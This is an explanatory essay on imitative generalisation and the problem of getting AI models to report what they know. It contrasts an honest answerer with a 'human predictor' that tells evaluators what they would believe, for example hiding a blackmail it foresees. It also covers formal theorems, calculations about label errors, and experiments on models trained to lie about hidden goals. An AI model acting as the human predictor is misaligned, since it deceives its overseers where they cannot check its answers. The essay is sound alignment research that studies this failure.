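# Imitative generalisation, and when a model should depart from the human answer it can predict

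## Answering honestly and predicting the human answer

Imitative generalisation is a proposed method for training AI models to answer questions that people cannot reliably answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want), proposed it in 2020 while working at OpenAI. The method responds to an ambiguity in training on human answers, which is that a model may learn to report what it has worked out about the world, or it may learn to predict what a person would reply. Both give the same answers when people are right. The answers differ when people are mistaken, deceived or ignorant, and those are largely the questions on which an AI's help would be useful.

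### Alice and the blackmailer

Christiano illustrates the problem with an example in which developers want to use a model to answer plain-English questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight, based on the last few days of video. To make training data, they split old recordings at some moment. The model gets the footage before the split, and people answer questions about what happened after it. The developers then use supervised learning, in which an algorithm compares the model's answer with the person's for each example and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer.

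To do well at this, the model needs a world model, a part that represents what is happening and what will happen. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. The people who label the data don't know about the blackmail. They would only see Alice send a man some money, and would assume she was repaying a loan. Somebody then asks the model why Alice will send the money.

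One model that fits all the training answers, the honest answerer, consists of the world model plus machinery for translating between that world model and English. It puts its own best estimate into words, so it mentions the blackmail. If it is debatable whether "blackmail" is the right word, its answers to follow-up questions at least let us judge for ourselves.

Another model, the human predictor, fits the same answers with the same world model, but it uses knowledge of how the training answers were produced instead of the translation. It predicts that the labellers would write that Alice is repaying a loan, and gives that answer even though its own world model includes the blackmailer.

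Let *s* be the world model's estimate of the situation, *q* a question, and *h* the reply that a person supplies. The honest answerer computes *T*(*s*, *q*), where *T* is the translation into English. The human predictor computes *P*(*s*, *q*), its best estimate of *h*. Training rewards only agreement with *h*, so if *T* and *P* both equal *h* on every training example, they get the same training score even though they are different functions. If two situations look exactly alike to the labellers but only one involves a blackmailer, the human predictor has to give the same answer in both, because people would, while the honest answerer can give different answers.

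To say that a model "knows" about the blackmailer means only that it uses facts about the blackmailer to make good predictions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the AI can predict the doctored picture correctly only if its calculations take the tampering into account. Knowing a fact in this sense doesn't imply that the model is conscious or that it can put the fact into words.

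The human predictor's words also mean something different from ours. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano imagined a world model that represents atoms but has no separate concept of a cat. Such a system can still converse about cats by predicting what people would say about them. But when it outputs "there is a cat in the room", you learn only that a person would say so.

The problem also arises when developers have people rate the model's answers and train it towards high ratings, instead of training it to copy human answers word for word. In this case, the human predictor is a model that works out which answer will get the best rating. The term "human predictor" covers any model that predicts the output of the process supplying the training signal, whether that process is one person or a committee assisted by software.

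The sources have several names for the pair. Christiano's posts call them the "intended" and the "instrumental" model or policy, the latter because it gives good answers only as a means to a good training score. Christiano and colleagues call them the "direct translator", which gives the answer a person *should* believe, and the "human simulator", which gives the answer a person *would* believe after seeing the same video. Other names for the human predictor are "mimicry embedding" and "evaluation simulator".

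### Honest and truthful

An answer is honest if it reports what the model believes, and truthful if it is correct. If the world model predicts that Alice will take the train and the model gives that answer, but she takes the bus, the answer is honest but false. If the human predictor outputs "the train" because the labellers would give that answer, and Alice does take the train, the answer is true only because the labellers were right.

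False answers can therefore have different causes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example with language models, which learn by predicting how texts continue. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, an early, weak model replies that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one replies that you get seven years of bad luck. The essay supposes, without having tested it, that the advanced model would say no if asked directly whether the superstition is true. If so, more knowledge would not correct the false answer, since the model already has the relevant fact. It gives the superstition because that is what usually follows such a question in print.

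Christiano concedes that nobody has a precise general definition of an honest answer. His case relies only on the weaker claim that "say what a person would say" and "say what is going on" are different rules, at least for simple questions like the one about Alice's money. Everyone can see this, because everyone grants that people can be mistaken or manipulated. What to do when the right answer is itself unclear, or depends on who is asking, can be debated later.

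### Why the training examples do not settle it

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, divides the questions into two sets. The training questions, *D*, come with answers to learn from. The target questions, *D′*, are the ones we care about, but they come without answers. For Alice, *D* might contain questions about trains and meals, and *D′* questions about threats that nobody saw.

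Her example, which doesn't involve deception, is a model learning to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in *D* stands on snow, but some of the huskies in *D′* stand on grass. One rule that fits *D* perfectly is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another is that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. The change from *D* to *D′* is a distribution shift, which means that the test cases come from a different source than the training cases, or come up in different proportions. If the developers had drawn both collections at random from the same pile of photographs, the cases would be independent and identically distributed (IID), and the developers could expect a rule that did well on a large *D* to do well on *D′* too.

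When two rules fit *D* equally well, the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions sooner than others, determines which one the model learns. Barnes thinks an ordinary neural network is unlikely to have a bias towards the sensible husky rule. People do have this bias, because they have ideas about what kinds of thing a breed name could refer to.

With questions and answers, a distribution shift is close to unavoidable, because developers can train a model only on questions whose answers they have some way to judge. These include questions people can answer outright and, as Barnes notes, questions where people can recognise a good answer and questions that an experiment can settle. She still expects much of what a model has learnt to lie outside all of these. So *D* and *D′* differ in the respect that matters, which is whether people can tell a good answer from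 a bad one.

The comparison with huskies has a limit, though. The snow rule gives wrong labels on grass, whereas the human predictor goes on doing what it did in training, perhaps very accurately, in the blackmailer case. A test of whether it matches human answers would show nothing wrong, so this fault is harder to catch than ordinary incompetence.

### The plain strategy, and who expects it to work

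The simplest response is to go ahead anyway. Christiano described this approach in 2021 and called it naive, though he didn't mean it was stupid. Developers train an AI on some task, such as making money for its owner, and at the same time train it to answer a wide range of questions about the world, using supervised learning on the questions that people can answer reliably. They then hope that it answers the other questions honestly.

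He wants the resulting AI's answers to include any knowledge that helps it do the task well, but he doesn't require it to explain its decisions. For example, if the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should tell its owner about the merger. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the two companies' executives spent the past month in talks, it should mention the talks too.

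Christiano and colleagues work through the same strategy for the vault. They attach a second output, a "reporter", to the AI that predicts the camera's pictures, so that both outputs use the same computation of what is going on. To get reliable training answers, they let a weak AI run the vault's machinery, because people can easily spot its attempts at tampering and so label every scene correctly. Then they ask whether the reporter would stay honest once a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its plans.

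A predictor may learn to answer honestly because it has already had to build up an understanding of the scene, and the most natural way to answer a question about the scene may be to translate that understanding directly. On this view, "answer as well as you can" is simpler to learn than "simulate a person looking at this scene, then report that person's opinion". Even Christiano and colleagues, who go on to look for failures, call the hope "prima facie plausible". After some seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large share of those who are optimistic about alignment expect something similar, namely that once models are smart enough, some strategy will get them to report their beliefs honestly. His impression doesn't come from a survey, but it explains why he thought the plain strategy deserved a careful attack.

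He has his own doubts, first because predicting people is natural too, especially for an AI whose main task already requires it. Such an AI already has the machinery for the human predictor, which may need less added to it than the honest answerer does. Mistakes in the labels also favor the human predictor. Astral Codex Ten points out that if people get even one training answer wrong and the AI can foresee the mistake, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, while "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" still does.

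Part of the disagreement is about the standard of success. The optimists are forecasting what training will probably produce. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they think a method needs fixing if there is even one coherent story, however unlikely, in which the reporter becomes a human simulator. They conclude only that there is reason to worry about the plain strategy, which is consistent with thinking the honest reporter 90 per cent likely. Their reason is that with flawless labels the honest reporter and the human simulator behave identically in training, and it is not obvious which one the training process would find.

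Some alignment researchers are more pessimistic than Christiano and doubt that any project of this sort can succeed. He says he differs from them in method, because he wants to find the simplest case in which the problem is hard before he concludes that it is hard. The Alice example is an attempt at such a case, and it does not depend on the AI having goals of its own or meaning any harm.

### How the problem took shape

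The literature is recent and comes mostly from a small circle. In 2020 Christiano wrote about what he called inaccessible information. Anyone can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting. The model may also represent what Alice is *thinking*, because that helps it predict her words, but there is no such check on that representation. Christiano feared that AI systems would use this kind of knowledge while people could not access it. He compared those people to a company run entirely on metrics it can easily test, which would use up everything it failed to measure, including its customers' goodwill. The human predictor already appears in this piece, as a policy that answers each question with the answer predicted to please the person training it.

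About a month later Christiano proposed "learning the prior", which left him much more hopeful. In January 2021 Barnes, who had worked on it with him at OpenAI, published a simplified account and introduced the name imitative generalisation. In a later conversation with Filan, Christiano described the idea as searching for a reference manual that helps people answer well, and then letting the people answer.

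During 2021 the emphasis moved to training models directly to answer honestly. Christiano published a proposal in May, which he called very much work in progress, and the account of the plain strategy in June. In July, Hubinger (2021) reported in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that he and Christiano had worked on the May proposal together and found numerous problems, along with patches for some of them. The report on the vault followed in December from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano had moved. The organisation's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

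Together, these writings raise three questions. How can developers train a model to depart from the human answer it can predict? When should it depart, given that doing so is an improvement only if the model is right and the person is wrong? And what data could teach it to depart, if every training answer ultimately comes from people, who cannot correctly label the cases where they don't know they are wrong?

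## Why training on human answers favours predicting them

If the honest answerer and the human predictor get the same training score, the score can't explain why training would find one rather than the other. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons to doubt the plain strategy, either of which could favour the human predictor on its own. The reuse of machinery for predicting people matters even when every label is correct, and foreseeable mistakes in the labels matter even if the training method would otherwise favour the honest answerer.

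### The cost in bits

We can make the point about reuse more exact by measuring models in bits. A model's description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to specify it. A simplicity prior gives a model of *n* bits a starting probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves that probability. If two models fit the data equally well, the shorter one stays more probable by the same factor.

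Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the world model takes a trillion bits. On top of that, the human predictor only has to locate the text within the world model that ends up in the training set as the label, which he puts at 1,000 bits. The honest answerer instead needs rules for translating the contents of the world model into English, such as what counts as a chair, or when a payment is a loan and when it is a bribe. Christiano puts these rules at another 10,000 bits, since much of this is convention that no short formula would generate.

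The 9,000-bit difference matters even though it is less than one part in a hundred million of either model's length. Both models contain the same world model, so its trillion bits cancel, and the human predictor starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. The figures themselves shouldn't be taken seriously, since 10,000 bits is only 1,250 characters at eight bits each, which would not fill a page of a dictionary. The argument depends only on the translation taking more bits to specify than the pointer to the label.

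The pointer can be short because one rule covers every question. Hubinger explains this for a model that draws logical conclusions from its world model. The honest answerer has to translate the question into a statement in the model's internal language, check whether the statement holds, and translate the result back into English. The human predictor can treat the question as a string of characters. It looks for a conclusion of the form "the person replies *a* to the string *q*" and outputs *a*.

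A model can predict human answers well only if it knows a lot about people. A weak model would predict them poorly, and Christiano thought it might score much lower than an honest one as a result. He expected this disadvantage to disappear by the time models reach human level. If he is right, good behaviour in a small model is weak evidence that a larger model trained in the same way will behave well.

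Description length may not be the right thing to measure. Training a neural network starts from some setting of its parameters and changes them in small steps, rather than listing models from shortest to longest. One reader of Christiano's May 2021 proposal objected on these grounds that "spending bits" makes sense if you draw models at random and discard those that don't fit, but not for a method that moves between neighbouring settings. Another reader answered part of this objection by pointing out that penalising a network for moving away from its starting point amounts to assuming a bell-shaped prior around that point, so one can convert distances into probabilities. But the conversion doesn't establish whether the translation lies further from the starting point than the pointer does. Christiano said he wasn't committed to the simplicity prior being a good one.

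However, the human predictor does more work per question, because it first estimates what is going on and then what a person would make of it. The honest answerer can skip the second step, so a training method that favoured fast models over short ones might favour honesty. Christiano mentioned this in 2020 but didn't see how to use it alone, since developers who always chose the model that needed the least computation would also make the model less useful.

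### Whether the world model already holds the translation

Christiano's figure of 10,000 bits for the translation assumes that nothing in the world model helps with it. But the people in the world model speak English. A model that can predict what they will write about chairs must contain some link between chairs and the word "chair", and the honest answerer could use that link too. Hubinger raises this possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* before he considers any remedy, because if the reuse works well enough, there may be no gap to close.

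The comparison depends on how many *additional* bits the translation needs once the world model is in place. If *r* of the 10,000 bits are already there, the honest answerer needs 10,000 − *r* more, and it becomes as probable as the human predictor when *r* reaches 9,000. Even with 8,000 bits already in place, the honest answerer needs 1,000 more bits than the human predictor, which makes the human predictor 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable.

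Hubinger finds it very plausible that the world model supplies enough to close the gap. Even then the result would be a tie, so the developers would still need something that favours honesty. He also describes two kinds of world model that would leave the gap open.

One kind of model represents people at a very low level, for instance as networks of neurons. It might predict every word a labeller will type without having any component that corresponds to "chair". It contains the labeller's vocabulary only as a complete recording of her nerve impulses would, and extracting that vocabulary could take as much work as writing the translation from scratch.

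The other kind represents people at the level of concepts and inferences, including their characteristic mistakes, because the mistakes help to predict what they write. Here the translation is easy to find but comes mixed with the errors. In the blackmail example, the world model contains some process by which a labeller gets from "Alice sends a man money" to "she is repaying a loan". The shortest way to specify the labeller's English is to reuse that whole process, which also reproduces the false claim about a loan. To get the vocabulary without the false inference, the honest answerer needs more bits to mark which parts of the process are language and which are error. Christiano had already allowed that a shorter translation might exist, but it wasn't clear to him that one could get it without bringing back the human predictor's faults.

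Hubinger's counterpoint considerably weakens the description-length argument but doesn't refute it. Whether the gap exists depends on how a trained network represents people, and we can't settle that by reasoning about description length. Hubinger assumed the gap was real for the rest of his analysis because he wanted to examine a two-output scheme that Christiano had designed to cancel it.

### Models that know little about people

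If the problem comes from the AI reusing its model of people, developers could try to withhold the information it needs to build one. Christiano considers this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He grants that an AI with no information about people would have no such model to reuse. In practice, he expects it to get some information anyway, because human artefacts reveal a lot about how their makers think. An AI with partial knowledge might learn a policy somewhere between answering honestly and predicting human answers. He is also uncomfortable with any safety measure that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system, and would prefer a method that works when the AI understands people well.

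*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a second route to human-like errors that hiding information also fails to address. Suppose the AI's world model doesn't use human concepts, so that nothing in it stands for "tree" or "diamond". To answer a question, the AI must translate its own description of the situation into the terms of a human world model. The simplest way to do this may be to generate the video that a camera would record, using the AI's world model, and then work out which situation, described in human terms, could have produced that video.

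For most scenes this gives good answers. But if a robber has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the generated video shows a diamond, and the best explanation of the video in human terms is that the diamond is in the vault, so the AI reports that it is there. The AI makes the same mistake as a person watching the screen would, even though it never consulted a ready-made prediction of what a person would say. Christiano thinks that keeping facts about people out of the AI's training material would not help, because the question-and-answer examples already contain enough information for it to infer the human world model.

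### Mistakes that the model can foresee

Even if the description-length argument is wrong and training favours the honest answerer, Christiano argues that this would not be enough if developers kept collecting labels and people kept making predictable mistakes in them. Only the human predictor fits the mistaken labels, so each one reduces the honest answerer's advantage.

In an invented example, the honest answerer starts 1,000 bits ahead, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the human predictor before training begins. Training scores each model by the probability it gives to the recorded label. The two models do equally well on questions with correct labels. On each question that people predictably get wrong, the human predictor gives the recorded label 32 times the probability that the honest answerer does. Since 32 is 2⁵, each such question reduces the honest answerer's lead by 5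 bits, and 200 of them eliminate it.

After 200 of these mistakes it has lost 200 × 5 = 1,000 bits, and its lead has gone. If people make one predictable mistake per 1,000 labels, that happens at 200,000 labels. At 400,000 labels the human predictor is 1,000 bits ahead. In general, the number of labels that cancels the lead is

lead in bits ÷ (cost per mistake in bits × mistakes per label).

Careful labelling therefore makes the honest answerer's lead last longer. With one mistake per 10,000 labels, it lasts for two million labels. Greater confidence shortens the lead. If the honest answerer is so confident in the truth that the ratio is about 1,000 to 1, each mistake reduces its lead by about 10 bits, and 100,000 labels are enough to erase it. Any fixed lead eventually disappears as long as the error rate stays above zero and the data keep growing.

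Only some labelling mistakes favour the human predictor over the honest answerer. Christiano imagines a person who glances into a room to count the chairs and writes "five", missing a sixth that is hidden from view. If the world model doesn't represent the sixth chair, the honest answerer also says five, and the wrong label doesn't lower its score. But if the world model represents both the sixth chair and the fact that the labeller couldn't see it, the honest answerer says six, the human predictor says five, and training moves the model towards the human predictor. Random slips, such as hitting the wrong key, lower both scores equally because neither the honest answerer nor the human predictor can predict them. Developers therefore learn little from a data set's overall error rate. They would need to know how many of the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, and a more capable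 model can learn more patterns from the same data.

The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of the human predictor because it compares only two models. Training might instead find a hybrid that answers honestly except where it has learnt to copy labellers' mistakes. Suppose a rule such as "leave out chairs hidden behind tables" takes 100 bits and covers all 200 mistakes. The honest answerer with this rule added overtakes the plain honest answerer after 20 mistakes, and it stays 900 bits ahead of the human predictor however many more mistakes of that kind occur. This hybrid would miscount chairs but still mention the blackmailer. If people's mistakes fall into ten unrelated kinds, though, ten rules of 100 bits each use up the 1,000-bit lead, and the human predictor covers all ten kinds as well as any that haven't come up yet. Label errors therefore favour the human predictor most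 when they are varied as well as predictable.

### The 2026 theorems

In June 2026 Friedl, Ward and colleagues published proofs about both training with predictable mistakes and training with perfect labels. The proofs concern how to get an AI to report facts that the people questioning it cannot observe, a problem that Christiano and colleagues had described informally in 2021.

They describe the situation with causal influence diagrams, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from a variable to those that depend on it. Some variables are matters of chance, one is the agent's decision (here, its answer), and one is the score that training rewards. For every variable except the decision, the diagram also gives the probability of each value given the variables with arrows into it. The authors use one diagram for how the world works and another for the agent's beliefs about it. The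 beliefs may be wrong, but the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.

The paper keeps the distinction between honest and truthful answers, and defines what an agent believes as the value that is most probable under the agent's own model, given its observations. In the paper's example, a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy can be honest and still make a wrong call. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest in every version of the environment covered in the paper.

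An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of training conditions if it gets the best achievable expected score under each of them. An agent that scores even slightly below that under any condition doesn't qualify.

**Theorem 4.1** shows that if an agent is in a position to guess a variable correctly, then beyond some level of capability its best guess is always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent can do nearly as well as possible across many changes to its environment only if its model of the environment is nearly correct. The error in the agent's probabilities shrinks as its score approaches the best possible. If the agent's observations settle the answer, the true probability of that answer is 1, so once the error is below one half, the agent rates the right answer above all the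 others.

Being "in a position to guess" is provably equivalent to having observations that fix the answer with certainty, which excludes the referee and his 99 per cent linesmen. Theorem 4.1 also covers only settings with a single decision, where the answer affects only the score. Within those limits, it supports the hope that developers who reward correct answers will thereby reward honest ones.

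The hope is harder to justify when the agent meets questions that its evaluator can't judge. In the paper's example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct, and later meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. As an illustration with invented counts, suppose the training set has 10,000 snippets, of which 6,000 are sound and 4,000 have faults that the engineer can find, and she labels every one correctly. After training, the agent sees 1,000 new snippets, of which 700 are sound, 200 have plain faults, and 100 have subtle faults that the engineer would pass as sound. Suppose also that the agent can recognise all the faults.

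| | Honest answerer | Human predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training snippets: matches the engineer's label | 10,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| New snippets: correct answer | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| New snippets: matches the engineer's opinion | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

No test on the training snippets distinguishes the two. A test on the new snippets would, but if the developers graded it against the engineer's opinion, the human predictor would score ten percentage points higher.

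**Theorem 5.1** covers training data that contain learnable mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 training snippets have subtle faults and the engineer passes them all. The human predictor still matches every label, while the honest answerer matches 9,900. Only an agent with the best possible score is robustly capable, so the honest answerer no longer qualifies. Training rewards agreement with the evaluator, so the optimal policy gives the evaluator's most probable verdict even where it differs from the most probable truth. An agent this capable also has an accurate model of the world, so in those cases it gives an answer it doesn't believe. Under the theorem, every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest in such a setting.

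Fewer mistakes are learnable here than in the calculation with bits, because each agent gives a single answer rather than a set of probabilities. Suppose the engineer misses 40 of the 100 subtle faults and the agent can't tell which 40. Calling all 100 snippets faulty matches 60 of her labels and calling them all sound matches 40, so the honest policy is still best. It stops being best when she misses more than half of some recognisable kind of fault. Under a method that scores probabilities, 40 misses in 100 would be enough to give the human predictor an advantage.

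The authors describe the agents covered by Theorem 5.1 as evaluation simulators, their term for human predictors. The proof shows that the agents behave this way under the training conditions, but it doesn't constrain what they do elsewhere, so the hybrid that miscounts hidden chairs and reports the blackmailer would also satisfy the theorem. That agent is dishonest by the paper's definition, since one exception is enough, but it isn't the model Christiano was worried about.

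**Theorem 5.2** assumes that the evaluator judges every training case correctly but would err in some situation outside the training set. It also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

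The proof compares two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable true answer, and the other rewards it for agreeing with the evaluator. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that always pursues agreement with the evaluator therefore performs optimally in training, so an indifferent method might produce it. When the evaluator errs, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, while an agent with the other goal gives the right one. In the table, the agreeing agent has a perfect record on the 10,000 snippets but fails to flag the 100 subtle faults.

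### How much the impossibility result rules out

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may produce the human predictor, and it gives no probability. The theorem would be true if every training run produced one, and also if none ever did but the developers couldn't rule it out. The same premises imply that training may produce an honest agent, since that agent is optimal in training too. The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, because if a method might produce any agent with a perfect training record, and the human predictor has one, then the method might produce the human predictor. The formal work is to define honesty and capability precisely enough to prove that the human predictor has such a record, which the example of Alice and the blackmailer had made plausible but hadn't proved.

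The abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The theorem supports this claim only for indifferent methods, and it does not establish whether real training methods are indifferent.

One possible solution is a helpful inductive bias. Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a training method that reliably found honest agents before human predictors, because the method would not be indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't rule out such a bias. The description-length argument gives some reason to expect a bias towards human predictors instead, but it depends on the disputed premise that the translation takes more bits to specify than the pointer. There is also some evidence that honesty can generalise from one kind of question to another. Anthropic tested several interventions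 on models that gave dishonest answers, including models it had trained to lie about a secret constraint or a hidden goal. The best interventions trained the models to be honest in general, on data unrelated to the tests. But Anthropic knew the right answers in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about questions that the evaluators themselves would get wrong. A bias that only broke ties would also not avoid Theorem 5.1, because the honest answerer scores lower when the data contains learnable mistakes.

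Access to the model's internals might also help. Theorem 5.2 concerns training that rewards the agent for what it says. If developers could read the agent's beliefs, they could reward it for answers that match them, which would distinguish the two agents even where the evaluator has no useful opinion. Friedl, Ward and colleagues suggest interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, as a source of such feedback. But the reading could have the same ambiguity. If developers fit it to human labels, it might pick out what the model expects people to believe instead of what the model believes.

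The authors also assume that the agent and the world have the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, which sets aside the mismatch of concepts described above. If an AI represents atoms and has no variable for "diamond", its model assigns no probability to the diamond being in the vault, so the definition of an honest answer doesn't apply to that question. The assumption makes the developers' job easier than it would be in practice, so relaxing it is unlikely to help them avoid the problem in Theorem 5.2. It matters more for Theorem 4.1, because there is no proof that a capable agent's honest answers are true if its concepts differ from ours. The authors acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that they give the evaluator a correct model of the world, which they call overly optimistic. In their set-up, the engineer can miss a fault because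 she can't observe it, but not because she misunderstands how code works.

Theorem 5.2 also requires some situation outside training in which the evaluator is wrong, and developers could try to break this condition. If people could judge the target questions correctly, predicting their answers and answering honestly would give the same result on those questions, and it would matter much less which one the model had learnt. Imitative generalisation takes this approach by trying to improve what people know when they answer, without trying to change why the model answers as it does.

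## How imitative generalisation works

In ordinary training, a network's inductive bias determines how it generalises from the questions it learned from to a new set. In imitative generalisation, people do the generalising and the networks only copy them. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a case that needs no machine learning and builds up to the method from there.

### From reading the data to reading an explanation

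His example is forecasting. *D* contains questions from the last few years and their outcomes, and *D′* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual approach is to fit a network to *D* and run it on *D′*. If several networks fit *D* equally well, which one the developers get depends on technical details. It might be the one with the smallest weights, the one the training algorithm reaches most easily, or the one that works best when parts of it are switched off at random. None of these properties has much to do with what a sensible person would believe after learning from *D*.

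If both sets are small, the developers can hire someone to read and learn from all of *D*, then spend some time on each question in *D′*.

Now suppose that *D* is still short enough to read but *D′* has a million questions. People who have studied *D* forecast the answers to a random 10,000 of them. A network learns to predict those forecasts and then answers the other 990,000. The network generalises only from some questions in *D′* to others, since the forecasters have already made the step from past to future.

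One reader asked whether this only moves the problem, because the network that predicts the forecasters has a strange inductive bias too. Christiano replied that the developers can draw as many IID questions from *D′* as they want, and that neural networks work well in that setting. As another reader pointed out, two network designs would still give slightly different answers after training on the same forecasts, so inductive bias still affects how accurately the network copies the forecasters. But the developers can measure that accuracy by collecting more forecasts.

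In the last and hardest case, *D* has billions of examples and a forecaster has time to read only a few pages, so the developers look for the best few pages to give her. These pages are the explanation, *z*, which might contain models for extrapolating trends, a few background assumptions and estimates of many quantities.

People make two judgements about a candidate *z*. They say how plausible it is on its face, which gives the human prior. They also assume it is true and say how probable it makes a particular answer to a particular question, which gives the human likelihood. Neither judgement requires anyone to think about more than one example from *D* at a time. A computer search compares explanations across the whole of *D*, which people don't have time to do.

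### The objective

The search looks for the explanation *z*\* that maximises

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every question *x* in *D* and its recorded answer *y*. Prior(*z*) is the human prior and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the human likelihood. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so an explanation does well if people find it plausible and if it leads them to expect the recorded answers.

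*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that a person with *z* assigns to the answer *y*. In practice a network has to stand in for the person. A reader of Christiano's proposal asked what would stop the network itself from storing useful facts about *D*. Christiano answered that storing them would not help, because the network is trained to predict what a person with *z* would say, whether or not that matches *y*. A fact about the data therefore improves the score only if it is in *z*, where the person can use it.

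Imitative generalisation also differs from a simpler scheme, in which developers reward a model for correct predictions and penalise it for explanations that sound suspicious. Under the simpler scheme, an explanation could be plausible but unrelated to how the model made the prediction. In imitative generalisation, a person makes the prediction using *z*, so an explanation that omits the useful information gets a low score.

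### The full loop

A direct search would need far too many human judgements. Comparing 1,000 explanations on a million examples takes a billion judgements of likelihood, and at ten seconds each, one person would need more than 300 years without a break. So the developers train networks to predict the judgements. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes sets out a procedure that amounts to the following steps:

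1. People judge how plausible various explanations are, and the developers train a prior model to predict these judgements.
2. People see a question from *D*, an answer and an explanation, and judge how plausible the answer is if the explanation is true. The developers train a likelihood model to predict these judgements.
3. A search uses the two models to find explanations with higher total scores.
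4. As the search moves to new explanations, people judge some of those too, and the developers retrain both models before the search continues.
5. When the search has settled on *z*\*, people use it to answer a random sample of questions from *D′*.
6. The developers train a final model to predict those answers, and it answers the rest of *D′*.

People are bad at estimating the probability that several pages of text are true. Barnes would instead ask them which of two explanations is more plausible, and train the prior model on the comparisons. Christiano likewise suggests asking for the ratio Prior(*z*)/Prior(*z′*). A ratio is enough because the search only has to determine which explanation scores higher, and the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two prior terms.

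The fourth step is there because a search for high scores also finds explanations that the models overrate. If the prior model has been trained only on short, clumsy explanations, it may give a high score to a long one that people would reject at once. Fresh judgements correct this. They also mean that the models have to be accurate only near the current *z*, not for every possible text.

### Which steps are IID

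Each of the three models learns from human judgements and then runs on more cases of the same sort.

| Model | Human judgements it learns from | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | Plausibility of explanations near the current *z* | Other explanations near the current *z* |
| Likelihood model | Answers to some questions in *D*, given the current *z* | The other questions in *D*, given the current *z* |
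| Final model | Answers to a random sample of *D′*, given *z*\* | The rest of *D′* |

The likelihood model and the final model do nearly the same job. Training one model on *D* and then running it on *D′* would bring back the distribution shift that the method is meant to remove, though it would take less compute than training two. Christiano told a reader who had pictured the method this way that developers should either use separate models or train one model on questions from both sets. Separate models can still share most of their weights.

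The IID arrangement matters because it lets the developers check the final model. Suppose they hold back 1,000 of the human answers to *D′*, and the final model agrees with 970 of them. They can then expect it to agree with people on 97 per cent of the remaining questions, give or take a percentage point. The plain strategy gives them no comparable estimate.

The check covers only how well the final model copies human answers. If *z*\* is misleading, people will give wrong answers to *D′* and the model will copy them faithfully. The whole step from *D* to *D′* depends on people having chosen a good explanation, so the method relies heavily on the human prior.

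### Two explanations of the husky

In Barnes's dog-breed example, the people labelling the pictures know what dogs are, but they can't tell the breeds apart and have no guide to consult. The explanation *z* is such a guide, and the search has to produce it. The candidates for *z* include the two rules that fit the training pictures equally well, "wolf-like dog" and "white pixels below".

This comparison uses invented numbers and base-2 logarithms, so the scores are in bits. People give "wolf-like dog" a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰. They find "white pixels below" much stranger and give it 2⁻³⁰. The training set has 100 pictures, in which every husky stands on snow and every other dog stands on grass. With either guide, people give the recorded label a probability of about 93 per cent, a penalty of 0.1 bits per picture and 10 bits in all.

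"Wolf-like dog" therefore scores −10 − 10 = −20, and "white pixels below" scores −30 − 10 = −40. If the search used only the 100 pictures, the two rules would tie at −10 and there would be no reason to choose the sensible one. Barnes makes the same point in AXRP (2021), an episode of Filan's podcast, saying that tuning the instructions until people label the training pictures well does not separate the two descriptions, but asking people beforehand whether the instructions are reasonable does.

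The choice then affects *D′*. A labeller with the first guide would say that a husky on grass is probably a husky, but with the second guide she would say that it isn't.

Suppose somebody adds pictures of greyhounds on snow and mislabels them as huskies. A person using the snow rule still expects the label "husky" and loses 0.1 bits on each picture. A person looking for a wolf-like dog gives that label a probability of about 6 per cent and loses 4.1 bits. Each mislabelled picture therefore reduces the sensible rule's lead by 4 bits.

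| Mislabelled pictures | "Wolf-like dog" | "White pixels below" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | −40.0 | "wolf-like dog" by 20 |
| 3 | −32.3 | −40.3 | "wolf-like dog" by 8 |
| 5 | −40.5 | −40.5 | tie |
| 6 | −44.6 | −40.6 | "white pixels below" by 4 |
| 10 | −61.0 | −41.0 | "white pixels below" by 20 |

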